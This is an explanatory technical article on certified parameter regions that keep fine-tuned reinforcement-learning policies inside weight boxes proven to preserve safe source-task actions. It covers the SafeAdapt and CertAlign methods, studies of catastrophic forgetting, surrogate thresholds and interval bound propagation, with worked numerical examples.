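# Certified parameter regions for fine-tuning reinforcement-learning policies without losing source-task behaviour

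## Why fine-tuning can erase learned behaviour, and what a certified region is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An agent that has learned one task often gets worse at it when trained on a second. To deal with this, researchers compute a certified parameter region, which is a set of neural-network weight settings that all provably produce a required behaviour. If training on the second task never leaves this region, the agent keeps the required behaviour from the first task, and the developer knows this before the training starts.

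### Policies and how they learn

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), one of the main works on certified regions, uses a small example called Frozen Lake. The agent crosses a grid of ice by moving up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Falling into a hole ends the episode. The second task has the same grid with the holes in different places.

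A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes a description of the state and outputs one number per action, called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities (each action's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each logit). During training, the agent samples from these probabilities so that it tries different actions. After training, it often takes the action with the highest logit, which is called greedy deployment. A greedy policy changes its action in a state only when a different action's logit becomes the highest, so the weights can change a fair amount without changing what the agent does.

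Training adjusts the weights θ to raise the expected return J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], which is the average sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Policies of this kind are usually fine-tuned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, and a second network estimates how much return each state normally leads to. PPO then makes actions that did better than the estimate more probable and the others less so. It also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a small factor in one batch. This restraint applies only to the states in the batch and resets with each new batch, so the policy can drift far from its starting point over many batches.

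### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something new. It happens because both tasks use the same weights and the reward measures only the new task.

A toy policy with three weights and two actions shows how fine-tuning can erase learned behaviour. In one state of the source task (the task learned first), suppose the safe action's logit exceeds the unsafe one's by w₁ + w₂. In a state of the downstream task (the task learned second), suppose the rewarded action's logit exceeds the other's by w₃ − w₁. Source training has left the weights at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the safe action leads by 1.0 in the source state and the rewarded action trails by 0.6 in the downstream state. Fine-tuning raises w₃ and lowers w₁ by equal amounts, leaving w₂ unchanged. Once each has moved by a little over 0.3, the greedy policy chooses the rewarded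 action downstream. Training continues to move the weights because a bigger lead makes that action more probable when the agent samples. By the time w₁ and w₃ have each moved by 1.1, the downstream lead is 1.6 and the source lead is −0.1. The greedy policy now takes the unsafe action in the source state, but the agent never visited that state during fine-tuning, so the change did not affect its reward.

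In reinforcement learning, forgetting can hurt the new task as well as the old one, because the agent's behaviour determines its training data. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found that a pre-trained policy deteriorates in parts of the downstream task that it does not reach early in fine-tuning, so skills it started with are gone by the time it gets there. In one scenario of the dungeon game NetHack, adding standard techniques for retaining knowledge raised the best score of any neural model from about 5,000 points to over 10,000.

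### How much does reinforcement learning forget?

Researchers disagree about how much large pre-trained models forget during fine-tuning. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters, on seven question-answering datasets in sequence. They compared supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates reference answers, with several reinforcement-learning methods, including GRPO, which scores a group of sampled answers against one another. They measured forgetting as the final accuracy on a task minus the best accuracy the model ever had on it, averaged over tasks. The result was −10.4 points for supervised fine-tuning and −2.3 for GRPO. On ScienceQA, the first dataset, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence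 with supervised fine-tuning, and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO. On MMMU, a benchmark of general ability, the model scored 52.1% before fine-tuning, 40.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 54.2% after GRPO.

Some of that gap may come from the set-up, because a model that changes less tends to forget less. The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times that of the reinforcement-learning runs, and their models learned some of the later tasks far better. On PathVQA, a medical dataset, supervised training ended at 62.2% and GRPO at 41.3%. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than earlier studies found if the developer chooses its settings with retention in mind.

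Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, raise a different objection. Lai and colleagues' datasets were released two to seven years before the model, so its pre-training data may have included similar material, and skills covered in pre-training are easier to keep. Luo and colleagues instead used five tasks released between May and October 2025, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on these tasks in sequence. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model compare percentage accuracy on each task immediately after training on it with accuracy at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a more recent relative of GRPO.

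| Method | Mean, just after training | Mean, at the end | Navigation, just after training | Navigation, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 46.14 | 15.26 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 85.85 | 43.20 |
| Supervised | 62.77 | 40.30 | 72.79 | 5.70 |

Both studies find that supervised fine-tuning causes the most forgetting, but they disagree on whether reinforcement learning reduces it enough to ignore. On the newer tasks, forgetting under reinforcement learning is clearly too large to ignore. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that language models lose acquired behaviour under reinforcement learning even when the training dataset stays fixed. Replaying past successes reduced this forgetting.

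Both groups also studied the penalty that GRPO often includes for straying from a reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When Lai and colleagues removed it, average final accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 59.5%, though training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO computes the penalty on data from the current task, whereas forgetting is a change of behaviour on data from earlier tasks. They prove that the loss of return on an earlier task is at most B√(HD/2), where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D the average KL divergence per token on the *earlier* task's data. A small divergence on the new task's data does not ensure that D is small unless the two tasks are similar.

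It is unclear how far any of this applies to the small networks in the work on certified regions. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when large robot-control models learn tasks in sequence by reinforcement learning, but notes that most earlier research on continual reinforcement learning found significant forgetting. An average is also the wrong measure when one particular behaviour matters, because a policy can keep 98% of its source-task score and still lose the one action that kept it out of a hole.

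### Boxes and certified regions

A certified region rules out that kind of loss by limiting the values the weights can take. The simplest shape is a parameter box, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. If the trained weights are θ and weight i has half-width αᵢ, the box contains every θ′ with θᵢ − αᵢ ≤ θ′ᵢ ≤ θᵢ + αᵢ for every i. The half-widths can differ, so a weight that the source task depends on may get a narrow range and an irrelevant one a wide range.

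In the toy policy, half-widths of 0.4, 0.4 and 2 for w₁, w₂ and w₃ keep w₁ between 0.2 and 1.0 and w₂ between 0 and 0.8. The safe action's lead in the source state, w₁ + w₂, is therefore at least 0.2, so every policy in the box takes the safe action there. The box still leaves room to learn. If a fine-tuning update would set w₁ to −0.5 and w₃ to 1.1, clipping raises w₁ to 0.2 and leaves w₃ unchanged. The rewarded downstream action then leads by 0.9 and the safe source action by 0.6. In a real network, the logits depend on the weights through several non-linear layers, which makes the worst case too hard to calculate this way. Interval bound propagation instead computes a guaranteed bound on it.

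Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give the general definition, under the name "locally invariant domain". It is a connected set T of weight vectors that contains the trained vector θ and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where φ is an error score on the earlier task, the expectation runs over that task's inputs x and labels y, and δ is the highest error the developer will accept. For a policy, the condition can be that it picks an acceptable action in every listed state.

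If the trained network fails the requirement, no certified region around it exists, so the method can only preserve good behaviour the network already has. If the network passes, the set containing only its parameters θ is a valid region, but a useless one because it allows no learning. Most of the technical work therefore goes into finding a large region.

The usual alternative is to fine-tune without restrictions and then retest the policy on the source task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that full retesting is often impractical, because it takes too much computation or time or because the earlier data are no longer accessible. A test also covers only the weights tested, so each update requires another test. A certified region is computed once, before fine-tuning begins, and its guarantee holds for every weight vector inside it. That includes the intermediate policies, which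 matters if the agent keeps operating while it learns. The guarantee does not depend on the new data or the training algorithm, so it would hold even if someone chose the data maliciously, provided the weights are kept inside the region.

If the best downstream policy lies outside the certified region, fine-tuning within the region cannot find it. The proof also covers only the requirement that the developer wrote down, while a re-test can measure anything the tester thinks to check, so a cautious developer would probably want both.

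The method has four steps. First, the developer writes an exact test that specifies which source-task states count and which actions are acceptable in each. A bounding procedure then computes a limit on how badly any policy with weights in a box around the trained weights could do on that test. Next, an optimiser enlarges the box as long as this worst case still passes. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the policy as usual, for instance with PPO, but after each update moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

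### Where the idea came from

Certified sets of weights were first used to measure a network's safety after training, not to restrict later training. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, so its safety can be measured as the probability that a network drawn from the distribution behaves safely. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) computes a lower bound on this probability. The method samples weight vectors, builds non-overlapping boxes around them, and checks whether every network in a box keeps its outputs within a safe set for a whole range of inputs. The total probability of the boxes that pass is the lower bound. The method handled networks with millions of weights in a few minutes.

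*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) used the box to constrain learning. Its algorithm, InterContiNet, gives each new classification task a box inside the boxes of all previous tasks, which bounds how much worse the network can get at any of them. Methods such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. A penalty only discourages such changes, and a large enough gain on the new task can outweigh it.

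Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took up this approach in December 2025. They argue that InterContiNet finds *some* valid region, which may leave little room to learn, so they search for the largest one instead. Their experiments were still in supervised learning. In April 2026, Anisimov and colleagues brought the framework to reinforcement learning with SafeAdapt, which certifies that a policy avoids unsafe actions. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, by the same three researchers (Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli), followed at ICML 2026. It introduces CertAlign, which is designed to preserve source-task behaviour more generally, and its experiments add the Lunar Lander environment to Frozen Lake. Matthew Wicker, of Imperial College London, is an author of all three recent papers and the 2020 one.

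The SafeAdapt paper calls its certified region a "Rashomon set". The statistician Leo Breiman used "Rashomon effect" in 2001 for the observation that many different models can fit the same data about equally well while disagreeing about which variables matter (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025). A Rashomon set is ordinarily a collection of such models. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, the 2025 paper by Gross and colleagues, applies the term to policies and defines it more strictly. The policies must have trained on the same data and behave identically in the environment, but differ internally, for example in which state features they rely on. Policies in SafeAdapt's set can behave quite differently from one another, as long as none of them picks a forbidden action in the source task.

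## Writing down the behaviour that must be kept

When a policy chooses among a few discrete actions, the developer can write the required behaviour as a list of source-task states, each paired with the actions that count as correct. A policy meets the requirement if its greedy action is correct in every listed state.

### Any safe action, or the same action

The developer has to decide how many actions to allow in each state. SafeAdapt requires only that the policy choose a safe action in states where some action is dangerous. In Frozen Lake, this means never stepping into a hole. A policy that keeps pushing against the edge of the grid satisfies this requirement, although it never reaches the goal and earns no reward.

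A stronger requirement allows only the action the source policy takes. If a fine-tuned policy keeps that action in every state it can reach, it behaves exactly as before in the source task and earns the same average return. This requirement is closer to the aim of CertAlign, in whose abstract Anisimov and colleagues write that any policy in the certified region "provably retains the source-task behaviour". The abstract does not define "behaviour" formally, but the most direct way to make the phrase exact is to require the same greedy action in every listed state.

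The stronger requirement leaves less room to learn. If a state has three safe actions, the weaker requirement lets fine-tuning switch between them, but the stronger one does not. The stronger requirement also preserves the source policy's faults, such as a needlessly long route or a dangerous choice in a state the policy rarely visited in training.

The two requirements also need different information. Somebody has to know which actions are unsafe before the developer can require safe ones. Requiring the same actions as the source policy takes only that policy and a list of states, but the list has to be longer. It must include states where every action is safe, because a wrong move there can still stop the agent from reaching the goal. A developer could also choose a requirement in between, such as allowing any move that shortens the path to the goal. The mathematics below works for any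 choice of allowed actions.

### Building the demonstration set

SafeAdapt starts from a set of unsafe states, such as the holes in the ice. Anisimov and colleagues then define an unsafety labelling function U, which takes a state s and an action a:

U(s, a) = 1 if taking a in s has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, and U(s, a) = 0 otherwise.

A state is safety-critical if at least one of its available actions has U = 1. The safe-action set of a state contains the available actions with U = 0. The demonstration set pairs every safety-critical state with its safe-action set. It leaves out states where all actions are safe, since no policy can break the requirement there.

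For example, in a three-by-three grid with a hole in the centre and the goal in one corner, the four squares that share a side with the hole are safety-critical. In each of them, one move leads into the hole and the other three are safe. No move from a corner square leads into the hole, so the demonstration set has four entries, each with three allowed actions.

The developer can build this set without knowing the transition probabilities. U depends only on whether the chance of an unsafe outcome is zero, so the developer can often write it as a rule. Anisimov and colleagues give the example that moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe. A program can then apply the rule to every state.

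The engineer still has to know which outcomes are possible. Suppose the ice is slippery, and the agent sometimes slides at a right angle to the direction it chose. In the three-by-three grid, the only safe move from a square beside the hole is then directly away from it. In a larger grid, a square with one hole below it and another to its right would have no safe move. SafeAdapt excludes such squares by assuming that every safety-critical state has at least one safe action. The definition is deliberately strict and treats a one-in-a-million chance of falling the same as a certain fall.

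Listing the states in advance, as a demonstration set, also keeps the requirement the same for every policy. A supervised-learning dataset does not depend on the network's weights, but the states a reinforcement-learning policy visits do, so a requirement about "the states the policy visits" would change with the policy under test. However, SafeAdapt needs a finite number of states, and the value of the proof depends on how well the listed states cover the task.

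The list usually includes states that the source policy rarely or never reaches. Ordinary training does little to make the policy act safely there, so it may fail the requirement before fine-tuning begins. Anisimov and colleagues therefore train the source policy further on the safety-critical states before they compute the region. This raises the probability of safe actions in those states, and the aim is for the policy to act safely in all of them.

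In Frozen Lake, the network's input includes the agent's position and a marker for the current task. The demonstration set contains only inputs with the source-task marker. A rule against moving right from a certain square in the source task therefore does not forbid that move in the downstream task, where the hole may be elsewhere. The network still uses many of the same weights for both tasks, so the marker alone does not prevent forgetting.

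### The exact test

Write z_a(s) for the logit of action a in state s. The exact test for one state is

φ(s) = 1 if the action with the highest z_a(s) is an allowed action, and φ(s) = 0 otherwise.

A policy meets the specification if φ(s) = 1 for every state in the demonstration set. Anisimov and colleagues define the critical-state safety rate as the fraction of safety-critical states where φ(s) = 1, so SafeAdapt requires a rate of exactly 1.

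This test captures the requirement exactly, but a gradient-based optimiser cannot use it. Suppose the best allowed action leads the best forbidden action by 0.3. If a small change in a weight cuts the lead to 0.299, φ is still 1. It stays at 1 until the lead reaches zero, then drops to 0. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. Enlarging a box requires information about which weights put the requirement most at risk, and a zero derivative doesn't provide it.

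### A differentiable substitute

SafeAdapt replaces the exact test with a surrogate, which is the total probability that the policy gives to the allowed actions. It computes the probabilities with a softmax that has a temperature τ > 0:

π(a | s; τ) = exp(z_a(s)/τ) / Σ_b exp(z_b(s)/τ), where the sum runs over all available actions b.

At τ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A lower temperature enlarges the differences between logits, and a higher one shrinks them. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the greedy action is the same at every temperature. The developer can therefore choose τ for the proof regardless of the temperature the agent used to sample actions in training.

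If a state has M allowed actions and the surrogate is above M/(1+M), the policy provably passes the exact test in that state.

1. The allowed actions have a total probability above M/(1+M), so their average probability is above 1/(1+M). At least one of them must therefore have a probability above 1/(1+M).
2. The forbidden actions share what is left, which is less than 1 − M/(1+M) = 1/(1+M). No single forbidden action can have more than that total.
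3. Some allowed action is therefore more probable than every forbidden action, so the greedy action is an allowed one.

The threshold is 1/2 for one allowed action, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. It does not depend on the temperature or on the number of forbidden actions. It cannot be lower. For example, with three allowed actions at 0.249 each and one forbidden action at 0.253, the surrogate is 0.747, just under 3/4, but the greedy action is forbidden. As Anisimov and colleagues note, the threshold approaches 1 as the number of allowed actions grows, which makes the condition very strict.

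The developer finds a lower bound on the surrogate for a whole box by applying it to worst-case logits. Interval bound propagation supplies these logits, giving a lower limit for each allowed action and an upper limit for each forbidden action that hold everywhere in the box. Because the surrogate rises with the allowed logits and falls with the forbidden ones, no policy in the box can score lower than the worst-case logits do.

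### Why a safe policy can miss the threshold

The converse does not hold: a policy can pass the exact test with a surrogate below the threshold. Suppose a state has one allowed action and three forbidden ones, with worst-case logits of 1.0 for the allowed action and 0.5 for each of the others. The allowed action always wins, so every policy in the box passes the exact test. At τ = 1, however, the surrogate is

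e¹ / (e¹ + 3e^0.5) = 2.718 / 7.664 = 0.355,

which is below the threshold of 1/2. At τ = 0.25, the logits become 4 and 2, and the surrogate is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3e²) = 54.60 / 76.77 = 0.711,

which is above it.

A value below the threshold does not prove that the policy is unsafe either. Anisimov and colleagues show that a policy certainly fails if its surrogate is below 1/(1+K−M), where K is the number of available actions. With four actions and one allowed, a surrogate below 1/4 means failure, one above 1/2 means success, and anything in between could be either. For example, a policy that gives the allowed action a probability of 0.355 passes the exact test if the other three actions have probabilities of 0.215 each, but fails if they have 0.625, 0.01 and 0.01. The surrogate value is the same in both cases.

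In a state with n forbidden actions, the surrogate is certain to clear the threshold if the best allowed logit exceeds the best forbidden one by more than τ ln(Mn), where τ is the temperature. In the example, M is 1 and n is 3, so this condition requires a lead of about 1.10 at τ = 1 but only 0.27 at τ = 0.25. The allowed action's lead is 0.5, which meets the condition only at the lower temperature. Any positive lead is enough at a low enough temperature, and Anisimov and colleagues prove that the surrogate converges to the exact test as τ approaches zero.

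If the surrogate is too strict, the search rejects safe boxes and leaves less room to learn. The final check does not have to use the surrogate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also use a differentiable surrogate during the search, but they require the certificate for the finished region to rest on the true specification. In the example, the exact test on the worst-case logits certifies the box because 1.0 is greater than 0.5.

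### The price of a low temperature

If τ is tiny, the surrogate becomes almost as flat as the exact test. When there is one allowed action and the surrogate has the value p, its slope with respect to that action's logit is p(1−p)/τ. The table gives this slope for the same logits of 1.0 and 0.5.

| Temperature τ | Surrogate p | Slope p(1−p)/τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.711 | 0.82 |
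| 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.9999 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 1.0000 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Lowering the temperature from τ = 1 to τ = 0.25 helps because it increases the slope, but by τ = 0.01 the slope has practically vanished. At that temperature, the surrogate stays above 0.98 as the box grows and the worst-case lead of the allowed action shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.05. The surrogate then falls to 1/2 by the time the lead is 0.011, where the slope is 25. The optimiser therefore gets almost no gradient until the lead is small, and then a very large one.

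In the SafeAdapt experiments, Anisimov and colleagues compromise by taking the smallest value of T between 10 and 1,000 for which the surrogate meets its constraint. T is probably the inverse temperature 1/τ, which would put τ between 0.001 and 0.1. If they had instead divided the logits by 10 or more, the probabilities would have been too close to equal to clear the threshold. If T is the inverse temperature, they use the highest temperature in the range that works, which keeps the gradients as useful as possible.

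A different formula might avoid most of this problem. Let S be the sum of exp(z_a/τ) over the allowed actions and F the same sum over the forbidden ones. The surrogate exceeds M/(1+M) exactly when S > MF, or equivalently when τ ln S − τ ln F > τ ln M. In the example, the left-hand side of the logarithmic condition equals the lead minus τ ln 3, so its slope in the lead is 1 at every temperature. The flatness comes from writing the condition as a probability, and an optimiser could use the logarithmic version without changing which policies pass.

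### When a higher score is less safe

Below the threshold, raising the surrogate can make a policy worse. Anisimov and colleagues give an example with three actions, the first two of which are safe, so the threshold is 2/3.

| Policy | First action (safe) | Second action (safe) | Third action (unsafe) | Surrogate | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | First, safe |
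| B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | Third, unsafe |
| C | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 | First, safe |

Going from A to B raises the surrogate from 0.60 to 0.61 but makes the greedy action unsafe. The surrogate is the total probability of all the safe actions, whereas the greedy action is the single most probable action. The first safe action loses 0.07 and the second gains 0.08, so the total rises, but the first becomes less probable than the unsafe action. Going from B to C raises the surrogate again and makes the greedy action safe again.

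The surrogate can also rise as the policy starts to fail under the stronger, same-action requirement, where only one action is allowed. Suppose the first action is allowed and the probabilities go from 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to 0.42, 0.57 and 0.01. The surrogate rises, but the policy starts to fail because the forbidden probability is now almost all on the second action.

SafeAdapt treats the threshold as a constraint, and the search accepts a box only if its worst-case surrogate is above M/(1+M). Above that value, the proof guarantees that the greedy action is safe however the probabilities are distributed. Without this constraint, an optimiser that only increased the surrogate could, in principle, move a policy from safe to unsafe along the way.

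### Protecting every state

The developer still has to combine the scores from all the listed states into one number. SafeAdapt uses the lowest score. If that score is above the threshold, the policy passes the exact test in every listed state.

A high average surrogate does not rule out failure in individual states. Suppose there are 100 states with four actions each, one of them allowed. If the surrogate is 0.999 in 99 states and 0.10 in the last, the average is 0.99, yet the policy certainly fails in the last state. To rule out failure in any state, the developer would have to require an average above 0.995, which a policy could reach only by being almost certain of the allowed action in nearly every state.

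In their supervised experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use "soft accuracy" as the surrogate, which is the mean probability that the network gives to the correct class. An average suits their purpose because the developer has chosen an acceptable error rate and does not much mind which images the network gets wrong. For a policy, it matters which state goes wrong, because the fine-tuned policy may pass through that state every time even if the source policy almost never reached it.

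Using the minimum also has drawbacks. At any moment its gradient comes only from the worst state, so it gives the optimiser no direct information about the others, and one fragile state can limit the size of the whole box. SafeAdapt is stricter still because it uses the same threshold for every state, with M set to the largest number of safe actions in any of them. If some state has three safe actions, the threshold is 3/4 everywhere. The state in the earlier example, which has one allowed action and a surrogate of 0.711 at τ = 0.25, would then miss the threshold, although the proof requires only 1/2 for that state. The developer would have to lower the temperature to about 0.22 for it to pass. Giving each state its own threshold, and taking the minimum margin above those thresholds, would be equally sound and less strict.

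## Bounding the actions of every policy in a box

To prove that every policy in a box passes the exact test in a state, the developer calculates a range for each logit over the whole box, then checks that no forbidden action can have the highest logit. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes these ranges by passing lower and upper bounds through the network, layer by layer.

Researchers first used IBP on networks with fixed weights and a varying input, for example to prove that a classifier gives the same label to every slightly altered copy of an image. Here the input is a single listed state and the weights vary. This makes the arithmetic harder because a fixed weight only scales an interval, whereas from the second layer onwards both the weights and the values they multiply are intervals.

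### Carrying intervals through the network

Each layer computes ẑ = Wz + b and passes σ(ẑ) to the next layer. The vector z contains the values from the previous layer, W contains the weights, b contains the biases (constants added to each neuron), and σ is the activation function. The box sets a lower and an upper limit on every entry of W and b.

If a weight lies in [w^L, w^U] and the value it multiplies lies in [z^L, z^U], the smallest and largest possible products are among w^L z^L, w^L z^U, w^U z^L and w^U z^U. Wicker and colleagues use this rule in their work on Bayesian networks. The sum of the smallest products is a neuron's lower limit, and the sum of the largest is its upper limit.

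The corner rule compares four products for every weight, which does not suit the fast matrix-multiplication routines that neural-network software relies on. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead use formulas that Siegfried Rump published in 1999. These describe an interval matrix [A^L, A^U] by its centre A_μ = (A^L + A^U)/2 and its radius A_r = (A^U − A^L)/2. The product of two interval matrices A and B then lies between

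C^L = A_μB_μ − |A_μ|B_r − A_r|B_μ| − A_rB_r and

C^U = A_μB_μ + |A_μ|B_r + A_r|B_μ| + A_rB_r,

where |·| takes the absolute value of each entry. To see why, write any matrix in the first interval as A_μ + a and any matrix in the second as B_μ + b, where the entries of a and b are no larger than the radii. The product is A_μB_μ + A_μb + aB_μ + ab, and the last three terms can be no larger than the three terms that the formulas add and subtract.

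For a network layer, A is the weight matrix and B is the vector of incoming values. The formulas use four matrix products, so bounding the logits in one state takes at most about as much computation as four forward passes through the network. In the first layer, the incoming values are the state s itself, which has zero radius, so the formulas reduce to the exact range, W_μs ± W_r|s|.

The biases are simple to include because the lower limits add together, as do the upper limits. An activation function that never decreases, such as tanh or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), is also simple, because the developer can apply it directly to the two limits. A function that falls in some places and rises in others, such as SiLU, needs extra care because its lowest value may lie between the two limits.

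If the intervals entering a layer contain every possible value, so do the intervals leaving it. The final intervals therefore contain every logit that any policy in the box can produce in that state.

### From logit ranges to a proof about actions

Suppose IBP gives action a the range [z_a^L, z_a^U] in some state. As with the surrogate, the worst case combines the allowed actions' lower limits with the other actions' upper limits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define this worst case for a classifier with one correct label, and Anisimov and colleagues extend the method to states with several allowed actions. The state passes if

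max z_a^L over the allowed actions > max z_a^U over the forbidden actions.

In each state, the lower limit on at least one allowed action's logit must exceed the upper limit on every forbidden action's logit, so that no policy in the box can choose a forbidden action there. If every state in the demonstration set passes, the developer has certified the box. Anisimov and colleagues plot the logit ranges for a four-by-four Frozen Lake grid, and in each safety-critical state some safe action's range lies entirely above the ranges of the unsafe actions.

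The test can reject a safe box if different allowed actions have the highest logit in different parts of it. Suppose two allowed actions have logits w and −w, where w ranges from −1 to 1, and the forbidden action's logit is always −0.1. One of the allowed logits is always at least zero, so every policy in the box is safe. But the test rejects the box because each allowed logit has a lower limit of −1, which is below −0.1.

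Researchers also use IBP over weights for other purposes. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) computes a box containing every weight vector that training could produce if an attacker altered a limited amount of the data. It then applies the same logit test to show that the attack cannot change a given prediction. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses IBP to bound how much a network's loss on a test example can vary across a set of weights. In both cases the box describes what training might do, whereas a developer using a certified region chooses the box and keeps training inside it.

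### A worked example

Consider a policy with two actions, A and B, in a state where only A is allowed. The input is 1. The network has no biases, and its two hidden ReLU neurons have weights 2 and 1. Action A has output weights (1, 0) and action B has (0, 1), so the logits are 2 for A and 1 for B. If each of the six weights can move by up to r in either direction, how large can r be before some policy in the box chooses B?

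The hidden values h₁ and h₂ lie in [2 − r, 2 + r] and [1 − r, 1 + r]. Both stay positive for r below 1, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.

For action A's logit, Rump's formulas give:

- a centre of 1×2 + 0×1 = 2;
- a contribution of 1×r + 0×r = r from the uncertain hidden values;
- a contribution of r×2 + r×1 = 3r from the uncertain output weights;
- a contribution of r×r + r×r = 2r² from both together.

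A's logit is therefore at least 2 − 4r − 2r². B's logit has a centre of 1 and the same radius, so it is at most 1 + 4r + 2r². The test requires 2 − 4r − 2r² > 1 + 4r + 2r², which simplifies to 1 − 8r − 4r² > 0. This holds for r below 0.1180.

With exact interval products, h₁ contributes at least (1 − r)(2 − r) to A's logit and h₂ contributes at least −r(1 + r), so the smallest possible logit for A is 2 − 4r. The largest possible logit for B is r(2 + r) + (1 + r)(1 + r) = 1 + 4r + 2r², the same as before. The test is now 1 − 8r − 2r² > 0, which holds for r below 0.1213.

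The true limit comes from working out A's lead directly. If A's output weights are a₁ and a₂ and B's are b₁ and b₂, the lead is

(a₁ − b₁)h₁ + (a₂ − b₂)h₂.

The lowest value of A's logit minus B's is (1 − 2r)(2 − r) − (1 + 2r)(1 + r) = 1 − 8r, which is positive for r below 0.125. At r = 0.125, the box contains a policy with hidden weights 1.875 and 1.125 and output weights (0.875, −0.125) for A and (0.125, 1.125) for B. Both of this policy's logits are 1.5. Any larger box contains a policy that chooses B.

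| Calculation | Lower limit on A's lead | Lead at r = 0.1 | Certifies r below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rump's formulas | 1 − 8r − 4r² | 0.16 | 0.1180 |
| Exact interval products | 1 − 8r − 2r² | 0.18 | 0.1213 |
| True worst case | 1 − 8r | 0.20 | 0.125 |

### Where the gaps come from

Rump's formulas give a lower bound on the product of a₁ and h₁ that is 2r² too low. The product is smallest when both numbers are at their lower limits, r below their centres. Both deviations are then −r, so their product adds r², but the formulas always subtract r², the product of the radii. The error is larger when the intervals are wide compared with their centres. For example, multiplying [0, 2] by [0, 2] gives exactly [0, 4], but Rump's formulas give [−2, 4].

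Even with exact products, the calculated limit falls short of the true one because both logits depend on the same hidden values. A's lower limit uses h₁ = 2 − r, while B's upper limit uses h₁ = 2 + r, and no single policy can have both values in the same state. Bounding the two logits separately leaves out this constraint, which adds another 2r² to the shortfall in the example.

Bounding the logits separately loses little here only because B's logit hardly depends on h₁. Suppose the output weights were (6, 0) for A and (5, 1) for B, which gives logits of 12 and 11. A's true lead is still at least 1 − 8r, because adding 5 to both actions' weights on h₁ does not change the difference between them. But even with exact products, the lower limit for A is now 12 − 9r and the upper limit for B is 11 + 9r + 2r². These limits certify only r below 0.055, less than half the true limit of 0.125.

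A simple remedy is to subtract the output weights before multiplying by the hidden values. Wicker and colleagues note that merging the last layer with the requirement in this way slightly improves IBP. With exact products, subtracting first recovers the full 0.125 for both sets of output weights, and with Rump's formulas it gives 0.1180 for both. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) also bounds the difference between two logits when a layer's weights vary within a box. The procedure that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe bounds each logit separately, so this looks like an improvement that needs little extra computation. With four actions, it adds only a few rows of weights, one for each pair of an allowed and a forbidden action. However, it restores the connection only at the last layer.

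### Why bigger networks get looser bounds

The same loss occurs between hidden layers. Suppose two neurons both output the same value x, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The difference is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. In a deep network, each value feeds into many neurons, and later layers combine their outputs. The intervals do not record that these outputs depend on the same value.

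Width makes this worse because the positive and negative contributions to a neuron partly cancel, while the radii are never negative and so accumulate. For a rough estimate, we can assume a ReLU network with n neurons per layer, half of them inactive throughout the box, and random weights with variance 2/n, a common starting point for training. The values then stay about the same size from one layer to the next, but their radii grow by a factor of about √(n/π), even without the uncertainty in the next layer's own parameters. That factor is 4.5 for 64 neurons and 9 for 256, the two layer widths in the SafeAdapt experiments. Training changes the weights, so the factors in a real policy will differ.

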